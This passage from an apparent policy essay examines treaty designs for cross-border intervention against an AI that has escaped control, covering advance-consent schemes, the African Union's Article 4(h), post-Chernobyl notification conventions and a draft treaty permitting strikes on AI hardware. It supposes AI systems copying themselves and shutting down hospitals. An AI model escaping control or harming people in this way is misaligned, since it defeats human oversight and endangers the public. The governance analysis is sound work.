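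States could not negotiate the scheme's contract and escrow account while an AI was copying itself, so they would have to sign a standing agreement years earlier. The later review would also need evidence that a strike could destroy. A sensible contract would require the intervener to send the logs to a neutral country before acting against the machines, and would require reviewers to presume against the intervener if the logs were missing.

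If a veto blocked the Council, the 2004 scheme would let a coalition of democracies hear the case instead. Buchanan and Keohane have since become sceptical of that idea because China and Russia would see the coalition as a military alliance against them. The coalition would be especially poorly placed to judge a case involving a runaway AI in China.

### Consent given before the crisis

In their later article they suggest that a fragile democracy could choose a group of states and authorise them in advance to intervene if, for instance, soldiers overthrew its government. The Security Council could cancel the agreement by nine votes, with no veto. Because the country would choose the interveners itself, it would be protected against a hostile neighbour looking for an excuse to invade. The agreement would also commit those states to strengthening the country's own ability to keep order.

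A small state with large data centres could adapt this plan to AI by naming the countries whose engineers may enter, the systems they may switch off and the evidence that triggers the agreement. This would be most useful in the second variant, where the government can no longer function or communicate. Buchanan and Keohane would let a legitimate government revoke its consent at any time, but not the people who had overthrown it. An AI agreement would need a similar safeguard against forged cancellations, such as requiring two named officials to confirm any cancellation in person.

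Advance consent would not solve the third variant, because a government that denied the problem could withdraw its consent. To prevent that, states would have to give consent that they could not withdraw during a crisis.

The nearest existing model is Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act, adopted in 2000, which gives the Union the right to intervene in a member state over atrocities. The Assembly of heads of state decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. The target state has no veto, and a member that wants to leave the Union must give a year's notice.

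The Union has never used this power. In December 2015 its Peace and Security Council approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi, where political killings were mounting, and threatened to invoke Article 4(h) if the government refused to admit it. President Pierre Nkurunziza said Burundians would fight the troops as invaders. The following month the Union's leaders declined to send them without his agreement.

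Lawyers also disagree about whether such a clause removes the need for the Security Council's authorisation. Supporters say the member consented when it joined, so the Union's troops would not be using force against its will. Opponents answer that a government that objects at the time of the intervention is not consenting, and that under Article 103 of the UN Charter, members' obligations under the Charter prevail over their obligations under any other treaty.

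Cyprus shows how a guarantor can abuse advance consent. A 1960 treaty let Britain, Greece and Turkey act with the "sole aim" of restoring the island's constitutional order. After a Greek-backed coup in July 1974, Turkey cited the treaty and invaded. The coup collapsed within days, but Turkish troops remain in the north. An AI treaty should therefore set a departure date that the intervener cannot extend by itself.

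### Notification and assistance after Chernobyl

States have found it much easier to agree on warnings and help. In September 1986, five months after Chernobyl, they adopted two conventions at the International Atomic Energy Agency. The first requires a state to report a nuclear accident at once if the radiation has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another country's safety. The state must give the time, exact location and nature of the accident, and later the data that others need to protect themselves. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

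The second convention sets terms for assistance. Members tell the agency beforehand which experts and equipment they could send. No state has to ask for help, but one that does specifies what it needs and keeps overall control of the work on its territory. The helpers must protect its confidential information. The convention also deals with costs and with legal claims against the foreign teams, which states would otherwise lose time negotiating in an emergency.

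AI developers' home states could copy most of this. A convention might require a government to warn others within hours of learning that an AI had escaped, and require companies to tell their government even sooner. Such a rule would have barred OpenAI from keeping the Medicare breach to itself for weeks. Confidentiality clauses would matter even more than they do for reactors, because foreign engineers might see a company's models. An exemption for military AI systems, like the one for nuclear weapons, would leave a serious gap.

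A duty to notify is of little use when a government lies. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia was a party to the notification convention, but it denied that any accident had happened there, and nobody could force it to admit inspectors.

### A draft treaty that provides for force

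The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Berkeley nonprofit where Yudkowsky works, has drafted a treaty with much stronger powers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a limit many existing models already exceed, and monitor runs above 10²². Owners could keep no more than the equivalent of 16 advanced H100 chips outside monitored sites. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), was also modeled on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

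Article XII of the 2025 draft allows "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. A member may take them on "credible evidence" that anyone is developing superintelligence, or imminently intends to, in breach of the treaty. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and outside emergencies it must follow milder measures such as sanctions. The member must publish its purpose, targets and the conditions on which it will stop. It may not annex territory, change the government or seize resources. Other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these terms, and an Executive Council reviews every action afterwards.

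These limits are better than anything in Yudkowsky's original call for air strikes. But the draft requires more agreement to inspect a site than to bomb it. An inspection requires the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own soil. A Protective Action requires no prior vote. The two governments would also review the attacks afterwards, including their own. The draft would be safer if members had to request an inspection before using force, and if a refusal counted as evidence.

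The legal effect depends on whether the target has joined. A member has at least consented in advance, though this consent raises the same doubts as the African Union's clause. A state that never joined has not consented, so an attack on it would need the Security Council's authorisation or a real case of self-defence. Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51 and say that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions", but a group of states cannot widen that article for everyone else.

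A state that leaves the agreement must give 12 months' notice, surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and accept that it "remains subject to Protective Actions". Because it agreed to that term when it joined, it has a weaker legal objection to an attack than a state that never joined. A cautious government might see this as a reason not to join, although states outside the agreement would lose access to advanced chips.

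The draft also targets people trying to build superintelligence. If a lawful system escaped by accident and began shutting down hospitals, Article XII might not apply, because nobody in the host state would be pursuing a banned goal. A treaty on loss of control would need its own trigger, based on harm and on the operators' failure to stop it.

Advocates of a ban disagree about how much force it would need. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that states which understood the danger of a race would rarely cheat, so the prospect of conflict might be enough to enforce a treaty. On their website, Yudkowsky and Soares expect most states to comply but want force available against any that do not. Neither argument helps much with accidents, because a threat cannot deter a government from something it never meant to do.

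### Why powerful states might refuse, and what they could promise

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. The treaty would end the American lead in AI and could expose secrets to inspectors. Advance consent is even harder to obtain, because no great power has agreed to let foreigners use force on its territory at their own discretion. Buchanan and Keohane also concede that a guarantor that promised to intervene could later decide not to.

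Host states fear that a rescue would become a theft or an occupation. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study the related problem of how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A public promise puts a government's reputation at risk, but the government might gain far more from breaking the promise than it would lose in embarrassment. A later president might also want different things. Patell and Guest therefore look for steps that would make breaking the promise difficult or impossible, as well as damaging to the government that broke it.

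Such steps are easier to design for a single shutdown than for a whole country's conduct. Foreign engineers could work only on machines with no outside connection, bring equipment the host had inspected, and leave every storage device behind. A third country could hold the only copy of the AI's files. The intervener could put money in escrow and accept a review it could not veto.

*Treaty-Following AI* suggests building AI agents that refuse any instruction that would breach a chosen treaty. An intervener might use such agents to prevent its own software from going beyond the named system. The idea still faces technical and legal obstacles, and a host state that had just lost control of one AI would have little reason to trust another.

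Reciprocity would be more convincing. If the United States or China wants a right to send engineers into other countries' data centres, it could accept the same terms for its own, with a team that both sides had approved in advance. The United States, for example, would then have to write rules that it could accept in Virginia or Texas.

Governments that will not go so far could still begin with a rule that they must report an escaped AI within hours. This would not require anyone to accept foreign troops, and it would give the host and its neighbours more time to stop the system together. Scher and colleagues likewise propose starting with transparency and confidence-building and adding the stronger terms later. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that even people who see no need to halt AI development should want the world to be able to halt it.
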